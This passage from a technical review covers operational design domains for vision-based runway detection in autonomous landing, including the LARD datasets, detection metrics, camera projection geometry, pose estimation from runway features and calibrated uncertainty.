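For such cases, *LARD 2.0* introduces tolerance margins and a category between inside and outside. A runway is In ODD if every parameter of the aircraft's pose relative to it is within its range. It is Extended ODD if at least one parameter exceeds its range but stays within twice the limits. The labels apply to individual runways, so one image can show an In ODD runway next to an Extended ODD one.

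Doubling the limits is straightforward for a range centred on zero, where a lateral limit of 3 degrees becomes 6. It is less clear how to double the vertical path angle range of 1.8 to 5.2 degrees. Doubling both numbers would give 3.6 to 10.4 degrees, which excludes the normal glide path. Doubling the width around the midpoint would give 0.1 to 6.9 degrees, which is probably closer to the intention.

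The margin raises the question of whether a detector should learn to find Extended ODD runways or ignore them. The answer depends partly on how one scores the detector. The usual measure is the intersection over union (IoU) of each predicted box and the true one, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) requires an IoU of 0.7 for landing and notes that most applications accept 0.5.

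Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a real runway, and recall is the share of real runways that the detector finds. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and accepting boxes with lower scores raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off by averaging precision over levels of recall, so a perfect detector scores 1. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this over all object classes, and is the same as average precision here because runways are the only class. Lindén and colleagues follow a common convention and also average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so detectors whose boxes fit tightly score higher.

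*LARD 2.0* trained two detectors with the same YOLOv8 design and settings. One had only In ODD runways as targets, and the other had both In ODD and Extended ODD runways, with no distinction between them. The test images came from airports that were in neither detector's training data, and contained 53,610 In ODD runways and 8,178 Extended ODD runways.

| Training targets | mAP on In ODD runways | mAP on both kinds | e-mAP | Extended ODD runways found |
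|---|---|---|---|---|
| In ODD only | 0.697 | 0.650 | 0.688 | 4,632 (57%) |
| In ODD and Extended ODD | 0.627 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 7,808 (95%) |

The detector with the narrower training scores higher when only In ODD runways count as valid targets. But this score treats every detection of an Extended ODD runway as a false alarm, even if the bounding box is perfect. When Extended ODD runways also count as valid targets, the other detector scores higher, because the narrowly trained one is penalised for each Extended ODD runway it misses.

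The extended metric, e-mAP, is meant to remove this dependence on a strict boundary. If I is the set of In ODD runways and E the set of Extended ODD ones, then

e-mAP = the maximum of mAP(I ∪ J) over all subsets J of E.

It calculates the score using the selection of Extended ODD runways that gives the detector the highest result. In effect, Extended ODD runways that the detector found count as valid targets, and those it missed are ignored. The result cannot be lower than the ordinary mAP on In ODD runways, because the selection may be empty.

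By this metric, the two detectors are nearly equal. *LARD 2.0* concludes that training on the margin slightly reduces precision within the domain and greatly improves detection just outside it. The improvement outside the domain is well supported, but the loss of precision within it is doubtful, because much or all of the fall from 0.697 to 0.627 could come from correct detections that the metric counts as false alarms. Settling this would require ignoring those detections and comparing the two detectors on In ODD runways alone.

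The e-mAP selects its targets using the detector's output, so it is optimistic and barely differs between a detector that finds 57% of the runways in the margin and one that finds 95%. It is useful for comparing models, but a safety argument would also need the separate counts.

The test also covers the margin unevenly. If all six ranges double in width, the margin has 63 times the volume of the domain it surrounds, but it contains only 13% of the runways in the test. The generator places each aircraft inside the cone of a target runway, so most of the Extended ODD runways are presumably neighbouring runways, or targets just outside a limit. Finding 95% of these does not show that a detector would work equally well at, say, twice the permitted bank.

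Still, the experiment supports the idea that extending a model's training domain beyond the constituent's domain may be useful. However, the second detector cannot distinguish runways inside the constituent's domain from those outside it, so another part of the system has to do this using the aircraft's pose.

### Training images outside the cone

A published domain describes a dataset only if the images are inside it. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 synthetic training images from the original LARD dataset against the cone of Cappi and colleagues and found only 7,868 (64%) inside it. They checked only the six pose parameters, because the images carry no information on weather or lighting.

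A likely explanation is how Ducoffe and colleagues generated the poses. They added Gaussian noise to the centre of each parameter's range, and because that noise is unbounded, some values fall outside the range. If each of the five angles independently stayed within its range in 91.6% of images, all five would do so in only 64%. Noise could therefore account for the finding, but this calculation doesn't show that it did. A difference in how the two teams defined an angle could have a similar effect.

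Cappi and colleagues had examined the same dataset and reported that the training positions spanned the whole cone. Both findings can be true, because a plot can show points throughout a region without showing whether others lie outside it, and their plot showed positions but not attitudes. A developer therefore has to check both that the data fill the domain and that they stay within it.

The experiment with the margin suggests that extra training images from outside the domain need not harm a detector. Such images are a bigger problem in a test set, because the measured performance then combines performance inside the domain with performance outside it. About a fifth of Dario and colleagues' 2,212 synthetic test images were outside the cone. They had trained their detector only on images inside the cone, and their results imply that it made an error on 20% of the test images inside the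 cone and 22% of those outside.

So exceeding the specified limits made little difference to this detector's performance. The images outside the cone probably exceeded the limits only slightly, and larger deviations might have been harder for the detector. But the comparison suggests that the limits describe how aircraft normally approach rather than where the detector starts to fail.

*LARD 2.0* replaced the Gaussian noise with uniform draws between fixed limits, taking ten poses per distance segment for every runway. The drawn values stay within their ranges, but combined rotations and differences between sources can still move a pose across the boundary.

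### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Developers can set ranges from recorded flights instead of asking experts for them. Lindén and colleagues did this with ADS-B signals, which most commercial aircraft use to broadcast their position regularly. They collected approaches to Lisbon from January 2021 and kept aircraft that were within 9 nautical miles of the runway, below 3,000 metres and descending at 2.5 metres per second or more. For each nautical mile of distance, they calculated the average and spread of the aircraft's height and lateral position.

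The lateral spread grew with distance, as the cone assumes, but it was asymmetrical because some aircraft turned onto the centreline late and from one side only. When Lindén and colleagues drew new positions from a fitted normal distribution, they got mirror-image approaches from the other side, which nobody had flown. They avoided this by shifting recorded positions at random within a box 40 metres wide. The choice of method had little effect on the detectors they trained, but moving to another airport had a very large effect.

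Lindén and colleagues chose the ranges for pitch, roll and yaw themselves rather than deriving them from the recordings. They caution that their position data come from A320s and may not apply to other aircraft.

In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) derive the domain's boundary from data. They argue that experts can often name sensible ranges for single parameters but find it almost impossible to specify in advance how the parameters depend on each other.

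Their method treats each recorded condition as a point in the parameter space and surrounds it with a bell-shaped function, called a kernel. The function equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new condition, the method combines the values of all kernels into one score:

score = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ).

If two kernels each give a value of 0.6 and the rest give nearly 0, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Kernels are wide where recorded points are close together and narrow where a point is isolated, so a stray recording does not bring a large area around it into the domain.

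Developers set the threshold by holding back some of the recorded conditions and deciding what share of valid conditions they will accept excluding by mistake. If they also have examples of conditions that must not be in the domain, the method shrinks the kernels around those examples until the examples' scores are low enough.

A simpler way to enclose recorded points is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all, but it also includes any gaps in the data. Christensen and colleagues removed a region from a set of collision-avoidance data and tested whether each method would exclude it. The convex hull wrongly included 55% of the test points from the removed region, and the kernel method included 4%. Supplying points from the region as counterexamples lowered the kernel method's rate to 0.6%. The approach cone has the same weakness as the hull because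 it uses one fixed range per parameter, which also gives a shape without dents or holes. It includes every combination of permitted values, even those that no aircraft would fly.

The kernel method, by contrast, leaves out too much. Christensen and colleagues applied it to two collision-avoidance functions, one vertical and one horizontal, whose true domains they knew. With the threshold set to exclude 10% of conditions like the recorded ones, over 99% of the conditions the method admitted belonged to the true domain. But it recognised only 59% of the test conditions inside the vertical function's domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal function's. Although there were 622,110 recorded points for the vertical function and 385,925 for the horizontal one, they left large parts of both domains uncovered.

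The difficulty grows with the number of parameters. In an artificial test with five parameters and sparse data, the method's default kernel width produced a region whose IoU with the true domain was at most 0.03 at a fixed threshold of 0.5. With narrower kernels, the IoU reached 0.59. An aircraft's pose alone has six parameters, and weather and light would add more.

Christensen and colleagues also warn that the method finds where data are dense rather than where operation is safe. The resulting domain includes dangerous conditions that appear in the recordings and excludes safe ones that do not. They offer the method to support experts, not to replace them.

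This limitation matters in landing because most recorded approaches are good. An aircraft 3 degrees off the centreline in gusty wind is rare in the data, so a domain derived from recordings might exclude it, even though its crew may need guidance more than the crew of an aircraft exactly on course. It would therefore be sensible for experts to set the outer limits of the cone according to where the system has to work. Recorded flights could then show which combinations within those limits are common and which the experts should reconsider.

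## From parameters to pixels

The limits of the approach cone are in metres and degrees, but a runway detector receives only pixels. To find out which images the detector must handle, engineers have to calculate what the camera would record at each permitted pose. Part of this calculation is geometry, because the aircraft's pose, the runway's dimensions and the camera determine where the runway's corners fall in the image.

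### Projecting a runway corner into the image

The usual model is the pinhole camera, in which light from each point travels in a straight line through a tiny hole onto a flat sensor. As *Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator* (2023) explains, this projection keeps straight lines straight but not parallel lines parallel. This is why the edges of a runway converge towards the horizon in a picture.

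Ducoffe and colleagues use two standard matrices to project the corners. The extrinsic matrix converts a position on the ground into a position relative to the camera, and the intrinsic matrix converts that into pixels.

Let P = (X, Y, Z) be a point on the ground, measured from the centre of the threshold. X is its distance to the right of the centreline as an arriving pilot would see it, Y is its distance below runway level, and Z is its distance past the threshold. C is the camera's position in the same coordinates. For an aircraft on the centreline, 330 metres above runway level and 6,000 metres before the threshold, C = (0, −330, −6000).

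The position of P relative to the camera is

(x, y, z) = R(P − C).

Here x is the point's distance to the right of the camera's axis, y is its distance below the axis, and z is its depth, meaning how far ahead it is along the axis. R is a rotation matrix that accounts for the camera's attitude. For a camera that is pitched up by an angle θ, with no yaw or roll, it is

```
    | 1     0       0    |
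R = | 0   cos θ   sin θ  |
    | 0  −sin θ   cos θ  |
```

With yaw and roll as well, R is the product of three such matrices, and the order of multiplication affects the result. The extrinsic matrix, written [R | t], is R with an extra column t = −RC, so a single multiplication performs both the shift and the rotation.

The intrinsic matrix describes the camera:

```
    | f   0   u₀ |
K = | 0   f   v₀ |
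    | 0   0   1  |
```

The focal length f is the distance from the pinhole to the image plane, expressed in pixels. The principal point (u₀, v₀) is where the camera's axis meets the image, normally at the centre. If u counts pixels from the left edge and v from the top, the full projection is

z · (u, v, 1) = K [R | t] (X, Y, Z, 1),

with the lists in round brackets read as columns. Multiplying it out gives

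u = u₀ + f · x/z and v = v₀ + f · y/z.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024) use this simple form for the four corners of a runway in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*. Dividing by depth makes distant objects appear smaller in the image.

A corner appears in the image only if it is in front of the camera and both u and v are within the frame. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) derives formulas for the ends of a runway with pitch as the only angle. As printed, the paper's visibility test accepts a point if either coordinate is within its limit, which would count some points outside the frame as visible.

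Real lenses also bend straight lines slightly, so *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* includes this distortion in its camera model. How pixels are numbered also matters a little. Santa Cruz and Shoukry put the principal point at half the image width, while *Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator* puts it at half a pixel less, because it counts from the centre of the first pixel. For the camera in the next example, mixing the two conventions would shift the apparent position of a runway 6,000 metres away by 3.4 metres.

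### The same runway at 6,000 and 280 metres

The images in *LARD 2.0* are 1024 pixels wide and high, with a field of view of 60 degrees in each direction. Half the width therefore corresponds to 30 degrees, which gives the focal length:

f = 512 / tan 30° = 887 pixels.

Suppose this camera is level and points along the centreline towards a runway 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres long. The aircraft is on a 3-degree path to the point from which *LARD 2.0* measures the vertical angle, 305 metres past the threshold. When the aircraft is 6,000 metres before the threshold, its height is 6,305 × tan 3° = 330 metres.

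Because the camera is level, R changes nothing and the depth of each end of the runway is simply its distance along the track. The near end is 6,000 metres away and the far end 9,000 metres. The calculation is then short:

- Width of the near end: 887 × 45 / 6,000 = 6.7 pixels.
- Near end below the image centre: 887 × 330 / 6,000 = 48.8 pixels.
- Far end below the image centre: 887 × 330 / 9,000 = 32.6 pixels.
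- Height of the runway in the image: 48.8 − 32.6 = 16 pixels.

At 280 metres before the threshold, the aircraft is 30.7 metres up and the far end of the runway is 3,280 metres away. The same steps give the second column of results.

| | At 6,000 m | At 280 m |
|---|---|---|
| Width of near end | 7 pixels | 143 pixels |
| Width of far end | 4 pixels | 12 pixels |
| Near end below image centre | 49 pixels | 97 pixels |
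| Far end below image centre | 33 pixels | 8 pixels |
| Height of runway in image | 16 pixels | 89 pixels |

During the approach, the near end of the runway becomes 21 times as wide in the image, but the runway becomes only 5 or 6 times as tall, because the aircraft is descending and views the surface at a flatter angle. The runway's image starts out taller than it is wide and ends up wider than it is tall.

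The projection also produces the labels for synthetic training images. Ducoffe and colleagues record the ground coordinates of a runway's corners once, and their software calculates where the corners appear in every image it generates. An error in the coordinates affects all these labels, and the effect is larger when the aircraft is closer to the runway. If a corner's recorded position is 3 metres off to the side, its label is off by less than half a pixel at 6,000 metres, but by 9.5 pixels at 280 metres.

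### Turning pose limits into image limits

Engineers can use the projection to convert the ranges of the approach cone into limits on the runway's position and size in the image. The position depends mostly on attitude. Pitching the example camera by one degree moves the runway up or down by about 15 pixels, which is nearly its entire height in the image at 6,000 metres.

The runway stays in the frame if, for each end, the camera's pitch plus that end's angle below the horizon is between −30 and +30 degrees. On the steepest path that *LARD 2.0* permits, 5.2 degrees, the near end is 10.8 degrees below the horizon when the aircraft is 280 metres away, so the camera can pitch up by at most 19.2 degrees before the near end leaves the bottom of the image. On the shallowest path, 1.8 degrees, the far end is 0.3 degrees below the horizon at the same distance, so the camera can pitch down by at most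 30.3 degrees before the far end leaves the top.

The pitch range in *LARD 2.0*, from 15 degrees down to 5 degrees up, is well within these limits. Without yaw or roll, the whole runway stays between about pixel rows 280 and 762 of the 1,024. Cappi and colleagues saw a similar effect in the original LARD images, where hardly any runways are centred near the top or bottom. They attribute this to the pitch range and to a watermark that users are expected to crop out. The runways in their real images also tend to appear towards the bottom right, apparently because of where the cameras were in the cockpits. A pose range therefore gives the right image range only for a particular camera in a particular mounting.

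Checking pitch alone is misleading. On the shallowest path, *LARD 2.0* permits an aircraft to be 4,500 metres before the threshold and 3 degrees left of the centreline, with its nose turned 24 degrees further left and pitched 15 degrees down. In this pose, the outermost corner of the 45-metre-wide runway is 510 pixels from the centre of the image. A bank of about 23 degrees can put that corner directly to the side of the centre, where the edge of the frame is 512 pixels away, so the domain only just fits the camera's field of view. A lens with a 55-degree field of view would cut the runway off in this pose, and a developer who switched to that lens would have to revise the ODD.

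The smallest box the detector must handle occurs at the far end of the cone. On the 3-degree path, it is about 7 pixels wide and 16 pixels high. On the 1.8-degree path, the aircraft is lower, so the box's height shrinks to 10 pixels. Moving 3 degrees off the centreline makes the box easier to find because the camera views the runway at a slant, which widens the box from 7 to 21 pixels. The hardest case by size is therefore an aircraft at the far end of the cone, exactly on the centreline and on the 1.8-degree path.

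*LARD 2.0* chose its image size so that runways would still be recognisable at 6,000 metres on a path close to 3 degrees. In the original dataset, most boxes are larger than 25 by 25 pixels, which Cappi and colleagues consider large enough for a person to detect the runway. In the example, the near end of the runway reaches a width of 25 pixels only when the aircraft is 1.6 kilometres from the threshold. A smaller runway, 30 metres wide and 2,000 metres long, would fill a box of only 4 by 7 pixels at 6,000 metres on the shallowest path. An ODD that limits distance but not runway dimensions therefore sets no lower limit on the size of the box.

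These calculations follow only the corners, whereas *Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes bounds on the whole image for a continuous range of camera positions. It works on Gaussian splat scenes, which represent a place as many small, soft-edged blobs, and handles up to 750,000 blobs. The bounds cover every image the camera could produce over that range, but only for the scene and variations that an engineer has modelled.

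### What pose does not determine

*Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator* divides image formation into two maps. One determines which pixels an object occupies, and the other assigns each pixel its brightness. The projection supplies only the first. In the example at 6,000 metres, an engineer can use it to find the about 90 pixels, out of 1,048,576, that show the runway, but not their colour or the contents of the rest of the image.

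One can write the complete process as

image = g(pose, everything else),

where g stands for the physical process that produces the picture. The second input covers a great deal.

| Part of "everything else" | Examples | Possible effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Height and direction of the sun | Shadows, glare, a dark or washed-out runway |
| Weather | Haze, cloud, rain, snow | Low contrast, hidden markings |
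| Runway surface | Asphalt or concrete, worn paint, tyre marks | Different colours and textures |
| Surroundings | Grass, buildings, water, roads | A faint runway edge, or other objects shaped like runways |
| Lens and sensor | Distortion, flare, dirt, exposure, noise | Bent lines, bright spots, blur |

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, use a function of the same form for a prototype landing system. Its inputs are the aircraft's state and the environment, but it includes the image-analysis software, so it outputs an estimate of the state rather than an image. They say that the camera image depends on light direction, lens flare and albedo (the share of light that a surface reflects) as well as position.

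The two inputs of g also interact. Haze, for example, reduces contrast roughly exponentially with distance. If 5% of an object's contrast remains at 10 kilometres, about 17% remains at 6 kilometres and 92% at 280 metres. The same haze could hide the runway at the start of the approach and make almost no difference at the end. Engineers therefore cannot test pose and weather separately and assume the results will combine.

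Some researchers simplify the second input or leave it out. Santa Cruz and Shoukry model a black-and-white image that contains only the runway's edges, so the pose determines every pixel. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (2023) uses a similar camera model but treats the image as the sum of a runway part and a part for other objects and noise. This suits a building beside the runway better than a cloud in front of it, because the cloud removes runway pixels as well as adding its own.

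In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) approximate g with a generator network trained on 10,000 simulated images from a camera on the wing of a taxiing aircraft, reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. The network produces an image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two additional numbers that represent the remaining variation. These two numbers were meant to capture changes caused by the aircraft's position along the runway, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible. Position along the runway would count as pose in a landing ODD, but here it became part of the remaining variation because it was not among the written parameters.

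Two numbers were a reasonable choice for tiny images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, but they would not capture the variety of real approaches. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that there is no established method for modelling the range of real-world images a system might encounter. *LARD 2.0* illustrates the difficulty even in simulation. It rendered the same poses in five image sources, and a detector trained only on images from the X-Plane flight simulator performed poorly on the other four.

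### The image-level ODD

Cappi and colleagues try to restate the entire ODD in terms of images. They begin with the infinite set of all images a camera could record during landings on a very large set of runways. They call this first version "unexploitable" because nobody can collect data for it or test whether a given image belongs to it. Dario and colleagues define the image-level ODD similarly, as all images that comply with the specified ODD, and describe two ways to check compliance. A developer can look up the conditions recorded with the image, such as the aircraft's pose, or measure properties of the image itself.

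To make the definition usable, Cappi and colleagues first project the approach cone into the image, which gives ranges for the runway's position, shape and size. They also translate other conditions into measurable image properties. For weather, these could be brightness and contrast, with ranges wide enough for all the weather the system must support. The distributions of brightness and contrast may depend on the airport, since Toulouse and Montreal have different weather.

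Such a translation loses information. Low contrast can come from haze, worn paint, a dirty lens or poor exposure, and a detector may cope with some of these better than others. Cappi and colleagues ask developers to justify each translation and examine how it affects the system-level parameters. Haze reduces contrast more at greater distances, so a justified limit on contrast would probably have to vary with distance.

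#### Four classes of visual concept

Brightness and contrast don't describe what is in the picture, so Cappi and colleagues ask experts to list the visual concepts that people use to recognise a runway, and sort them by the effect they should have on detection.

| Class | Intended role | Runway example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Essential, so an object without it is not a runway | Four-sided shape, clear boundary, piano markings |
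| Secondary | Supports the detection, but may be absent | Control tower, parallel taxiway, tyre marks |
| Tertiary | Should make no difference | Seasonal colour of the vegetation, nearby mountains |
| Quaternary | Evidence that the object is something else | Cars and a central divider, which indicate a motorway |

The fourth class comes from the detector's mistakes. If the detector keeps identifying motorways as runways, developers can list the features that distinguish a motorway from a runway and treat them as evidence against a detection.

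The classes are also useful after training. Developers can use explainability methods to estimate which parts of an image influenced a correct detection. If the network relied on tyre marks, it must also work without them, because not every runway has heavy marks. If it relied on a nearby lake, the detection was right for the wrong reason, and Cappi and colleagues recommend changing the training data or retraining the network.

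The useful concepts change with distance. From a few kilometres away, the runway's overall shape and larger markings matter most, and the airport and its control tower can help. From a few hundred metres, the piano (the threshold stripes), the runway number and the markings on nearby taxiways become clear.

The projection shows roughly where this change happens. The stripes of the piano are about 1.8 metres wide. With the camera in the example, each stripe is about a quarter of a pixel wide at 6,000 metres and reaches one pixel at about 1,600 metres. For most of the approach, the detector cannot distinguish the stripes, even though they belong to a primary concept. Taken literally, the rule that a runway must show every primary concept would reject all distant runways. A distant stretch of motorway may also have the same outline as a runway and an equally clear boundary, while its lane markings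 and divider are too small to identify it.

Some of the classes also overlap. Cappi and colleagues class a clear boundary between the runway and its surroundings as a primary concept and the difference in colour between them as a secondary one, although the colour difference often makes the boundary visible. A quaternary concept, such as an inspection vehicle, can also appear on a real runway. A detector that classified the scene as a motorway because of the vehicle would miss the runway.

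The concepts are therefore much less precise than the pose ranges. An engineer can calculate whether a path angle is below 3.8 degrees, but Cappi and colleagues do not say how clear a boundary has to be or how much of the piano may be worn away. The checks they report on LARD mostly concern geometry, such as runway positions, box shapes and distances. For surfaces and surroundings, they rely on the airports being spread worldwide. To turn the concepts into testable requirements, developers would need to measure each one and specify the distances at which it applies, much as *LARD 2.0* sets different yaw and roll limits for different parts of the approach.

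## From pixels and other sensors back to parameters

The projection maps a pose to pixel positions. A landing system has to do the inverse and map an image to a point in the parameter space. This inverse map is harder to build because the image also depends on light, weather and surroundings, and the system should find the same pose whatever they are. The answer may also not be unique, since different poses can produce almost identical images.

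Engineers have either trained a network to output the distance and angles directly or had it locate features of the runway and calculated the pose from those.

### Training a network to output distance and angles

Wayfinder, a project at Airbus's Californian innovation centre Acubed, used the direct approach in its part of ATTOL. Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* describes a single network with shared early layers and several output branches. Some branches draw boxes around runways and markings, and the others estimate the distance to the runway and the localizer and glide-slope deviations. The localizer and glide slope are the lateral and vertical beams of an ILS, so these deviations correspond closely to the lateral and vertical path angles.

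People can mark a runway's outline in a photograph but cannot read a distance or an angle from the image, so the team computed the distance and angle labels from the aircraft's recorded position and attitude. Because it had only a few real landings, all at Toulouse, the team trained the network on images from the X-Plane flight simulator.

On simulated images, the distance estimates were typically within a few percent of the truth. A 3% error at 6,000 metres would be 180 metres. The angle estimates were less satisfactory, because an error of 0.1 degrees is large when the glide-slope range is 0.7 degrees either way. Acubed reports that the network also did surprisingly well on real images but gives no figures.

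A wide runway far away can look like a narrow one nearby, so the direct route requires the network to estimate the runway's size from its appearance. More training data may not fix this weakness. Acubed proposes supplying the runway's dimensions as an additional input.

### Calculating the pose from runway features

Daedalean's system follows the other route. Take the example camera again, level and pointing along the centreline of a 45-metre-wide runway whose threshold is 6,000 metres away. If the network has located the runway's edges and near end without error, software can find the pose in four steps:

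1. Extend the two long edges until they meet. They meet on the horizon, in the direction in which the runway points, so the offset of this point from the image centre gives the camera's pitch and yaw. Here the offset is zero, and so are both angles.
2. Measure the angle between the edges, which is 7.8 degrees. From the centreline, the tangent of half this angle equals half the runway's width divided by the camera's height. The height is therefore 22.5 / tan 3.9° = 330 metres.
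3. Measure how far the near end lies below the meeting point, which is 48.8 pixels. The distance is the focal length times the height divided by this number, or 887 × 330 / 48.8 = 6,000 metres.
4. Convert the result into the parameters of the ODD. The point from which *LARD 2.0* measures the vertical path angle is another 305 metres away, so the angle is arctan(330 / 6,305) = 3.0 degrees.

If the aircraft is off the centreline, the two runway edges lean by different amounts in the image, and if the aircraft is banked, the near end of the runway is tilted. Balduzzi and colleagues apply the same principle with their six image quantities.

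Step 2 is sensitive to small errors. The runway is only 16 pixels tall in this image, so moving one corner sideways by 0.3 pixels turns an edge by about a degree and changes the calculated height by 40 to 50 metres. This helps explain why Balduzzi and colleagues did not want to derive the edges from individual corners.

A Perspective-n-Point solver finds the pose by search instead of by formula. It starts from a guessed pose and adjusts it to reduce the sum of the squared pixel differences between the projected and detected positions of the keypoints (corners or other points whose surveyed positions are in a database). Keypoints that the network located with less certainty get less weight. Each keypoint provides two measurements, so solving for the six unknowns takes at least three keypoints, and four corners provide two extra measurements. Valentin et al. (2024) note that standard search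 methods usually succeed if the aircraft is at least one degree above the runway, but that the computed pose becomes very sensitive to small pixel errors at low altitude.

This route depends on an accurate database and enough visible features, but engineers can inspect the intermediate result by checking whether a corner is in the right place. They can also enter a different runway width or focal length without training a network to account for its effect on distance. Direct regression gives an estimate, such as 4,500 metres, without showing how the network arrived at it.

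### What a one-pixel error costs

Suppose the width of the runway's near end is the only cue to distance. Then

distance = focal length × runway width / width in pixels.

At 6,000 metres, the near end is 6.65 pixels wide. If the network makes it one pixel too narrow, the calculated distance is about 7,060 metres, and if one pixel too wide, about 5,220 metres. The error is thus roughly 900 metres. At 280 metres, the near end is 142.5 pixels wide and the same mistake changes the distance by only 2 metres. For small errors, the relationship is

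distance error ≈ pixel error × distance² / (focal length × runway width),

so halving the distance reduces the error to a quarter.

Other information can reduce this error considerably. If an inertial sensor supplies the camera's pitch, the position of the horizon in the image is known. The near and far ends of the 3,000-metre runway are 48.8 and 32.5 pixels below it, and the distance is 3,000 × 32.5 / (48.8 − 32.5). A one-pixel error in the near end now changes the distance estimate by about 350 to 390 metres. If an altimeter also supplies the height above the runway, the position of the near end alone determines the distance, and the same error changes the estimate by about 120 metres. The pitch must be accurate, because an error of 0.065 degrees also shifts the runway by one pixel relative to the horizon.

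Using more keypoints helps average out random errors. If the errors are independent, four times as many keypoints should roughly halve the effect of noise. The benefit is likely to be smaller for points along a single blurred runway edge, because the network may misplace all of them in the same direction.

### When several poses fit the same image

Some pose errors remain even if the network locates every corner perfectly. A runway 60 metres wide and 4,000 metres long, seen from 8,000 metres away and 440 metres up, has its corners at the same pixels as the 45-metre runway in the example, because every length is larger by a third and the camera cannot measure scale. The threshold stripes (the "piano") have a standard width and could reveal the difference, but they are too narrow to make out at this distance. If a database entry has both runway dimensions wrong by the same factor, the estimated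 distance and height are wrong by that factor too, but the path angles are still correct.

Runway slope can cause an error in the estimated vertical path angle. Suppose the example runway rises by 1%, putting its far end 30 metres higher than its near end. The runway then looks taller in the image, 19 pixels instead of 16. If the solver assumes a level runway and has to estimate pitch itself, it places the aircraft 390 metres above the threshold instead of 330, and calculates a vertical path angle of 3.5 degrees instead of 3.0. Pilots can make the same error on visual approaches. Giving the solver surveyed elevations for both ends of the runway would remove the error.

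Pitch and distance are also hard to tell apart. If the aircraft moves forward 300 metres at constant height, the near end of the runway moves down by 2.6 pixels in the image and the far end by 1.1. Raising the nose by 0.12 degrees moves both ends down by about 1.8 pixels. The two images differ by less than a pixel at every corner, so a solver working with one-pixel errors can hardly distinguish them.

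The system therefore has to report how uncertain its estimate is. For an ODD that ends at 6,000 metres, an estimate of 5,500 metres is reassuring if its likely error is 50 metres, but not if it is 900 metres.

### Calibrated uncertainty

A stated uncertainty should be calibrated, meaning it matches the errors that actually occur. For example, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time should do so in 95% of cases. The intervals should also be narrow, a property statisticians call sharpness, because a system could be calibrated by always giving the same very wide interval.

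Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to output a position and a standard deviation for each runway corner. For each corner, the network produces a coarse grid of scores and takes a weighted average of the grid positions, which allows it to locate the corner more finely than the grid. The training method penalises each coordinate by a loss function. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this is usually

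loss = ½ (error / σ)² + log σ.

The first term heavily penalizes the network for making a large error when it outputs a small σ. The second term keeps it from always outputting a large σ. Valentin and colleagues' formula, as printed, gives the second term twice its usual weight, which would make the network overconfident, but this may be a misprint.

Valentin and colleagues trained on 10,093 LARD images and validated on 1,261. Three versions of the network had average errors between 0.50 and 0.80 pixels, compared with 1.46 to 10.59 pixels for the same networks with a conventional output layer. The simplest version typically predicted a standard deviation of about one pixel. It was slightly overconfident, and they suggest increasing the predicted standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use.

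Two details make these results look better than they would be in an aircraft. The training and validation images came from a random split of one dataset, so the network had probably seen many of the validation runways during training. The team also cropped a 224-by-224-pixel square around each runway and shrank the image first if the runway was too big, so half a pixel in a shrunken image can be a pixel or more in the original.

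The next task is to turn pixel uncertainty into pose uncertainty. In their 2024 paper, Valentin and colleagues compare three ways of doing this for an aircraft's position:

| Method | How it works | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated least squares | Adds random noise to the corners and solves for the position 100 to 500 times | 54 to 311 ms |
| Linear approximation | Solves once and calculates how small pixel errors would shift the answer | 0.4 ms |
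| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Draws 100 to 500 positions according to how well each explains the corners | 53 to 183 ms |

In simulation, all three methods were well calibrated when the corner errors were independent and normally distributed. When a quarter of the errors came from a distribution three times as wide, the linear approximation was no longer calibrated, while the two slower methods still were.

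Errors at different corners can also be correlated, as Valentin and colleagues have observed in real measurements. When they ignored this correlation in a simulation, all three methods produced overconfident estimates. The estimates looked sharper, which could mislead a developer who checked only sharpness.

A system can also combine successive images in a Kalman filter, which weights each new measurement by its stated uncertainty. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) explains that a vision measurement therefore needs a calibrated uncertainty before the filter can combine it with measurements from other sensors. If the camera's stated uncertainty were too low, the filter would give it more weight than better instruments. On recordings from one real approach, Valentin and colleagues' filter halved the uncertainty in each direction. They used only one image per second because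 errors in images taken closer together were too similar.

The filtered uncertainties were calibrated for distance, sideways position and height separately, but not jointly. This matters for the approach cone because the vertical path angle depends on both height and distance. If both are too large by the same factor, the angle is still correct, but if one is too large and the other too small, the angle is further off than either error alone would make it. If the system's estimate of how these errors are related is wrong, its estimate of how close the aircraft is to the edge of its ODD can be wrong too.

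### Consistency checks from satellite navigation

A network can output a wrong estimate with a small uncertainty. Satellite navigation receivers have a similar problem when a satellite transmits a faulty signal, and they solve it with redundancy. If a receiver picks up more satellites than it needs to compute a position, it can check whether the measurements are consistent with each other. This method is called Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM).

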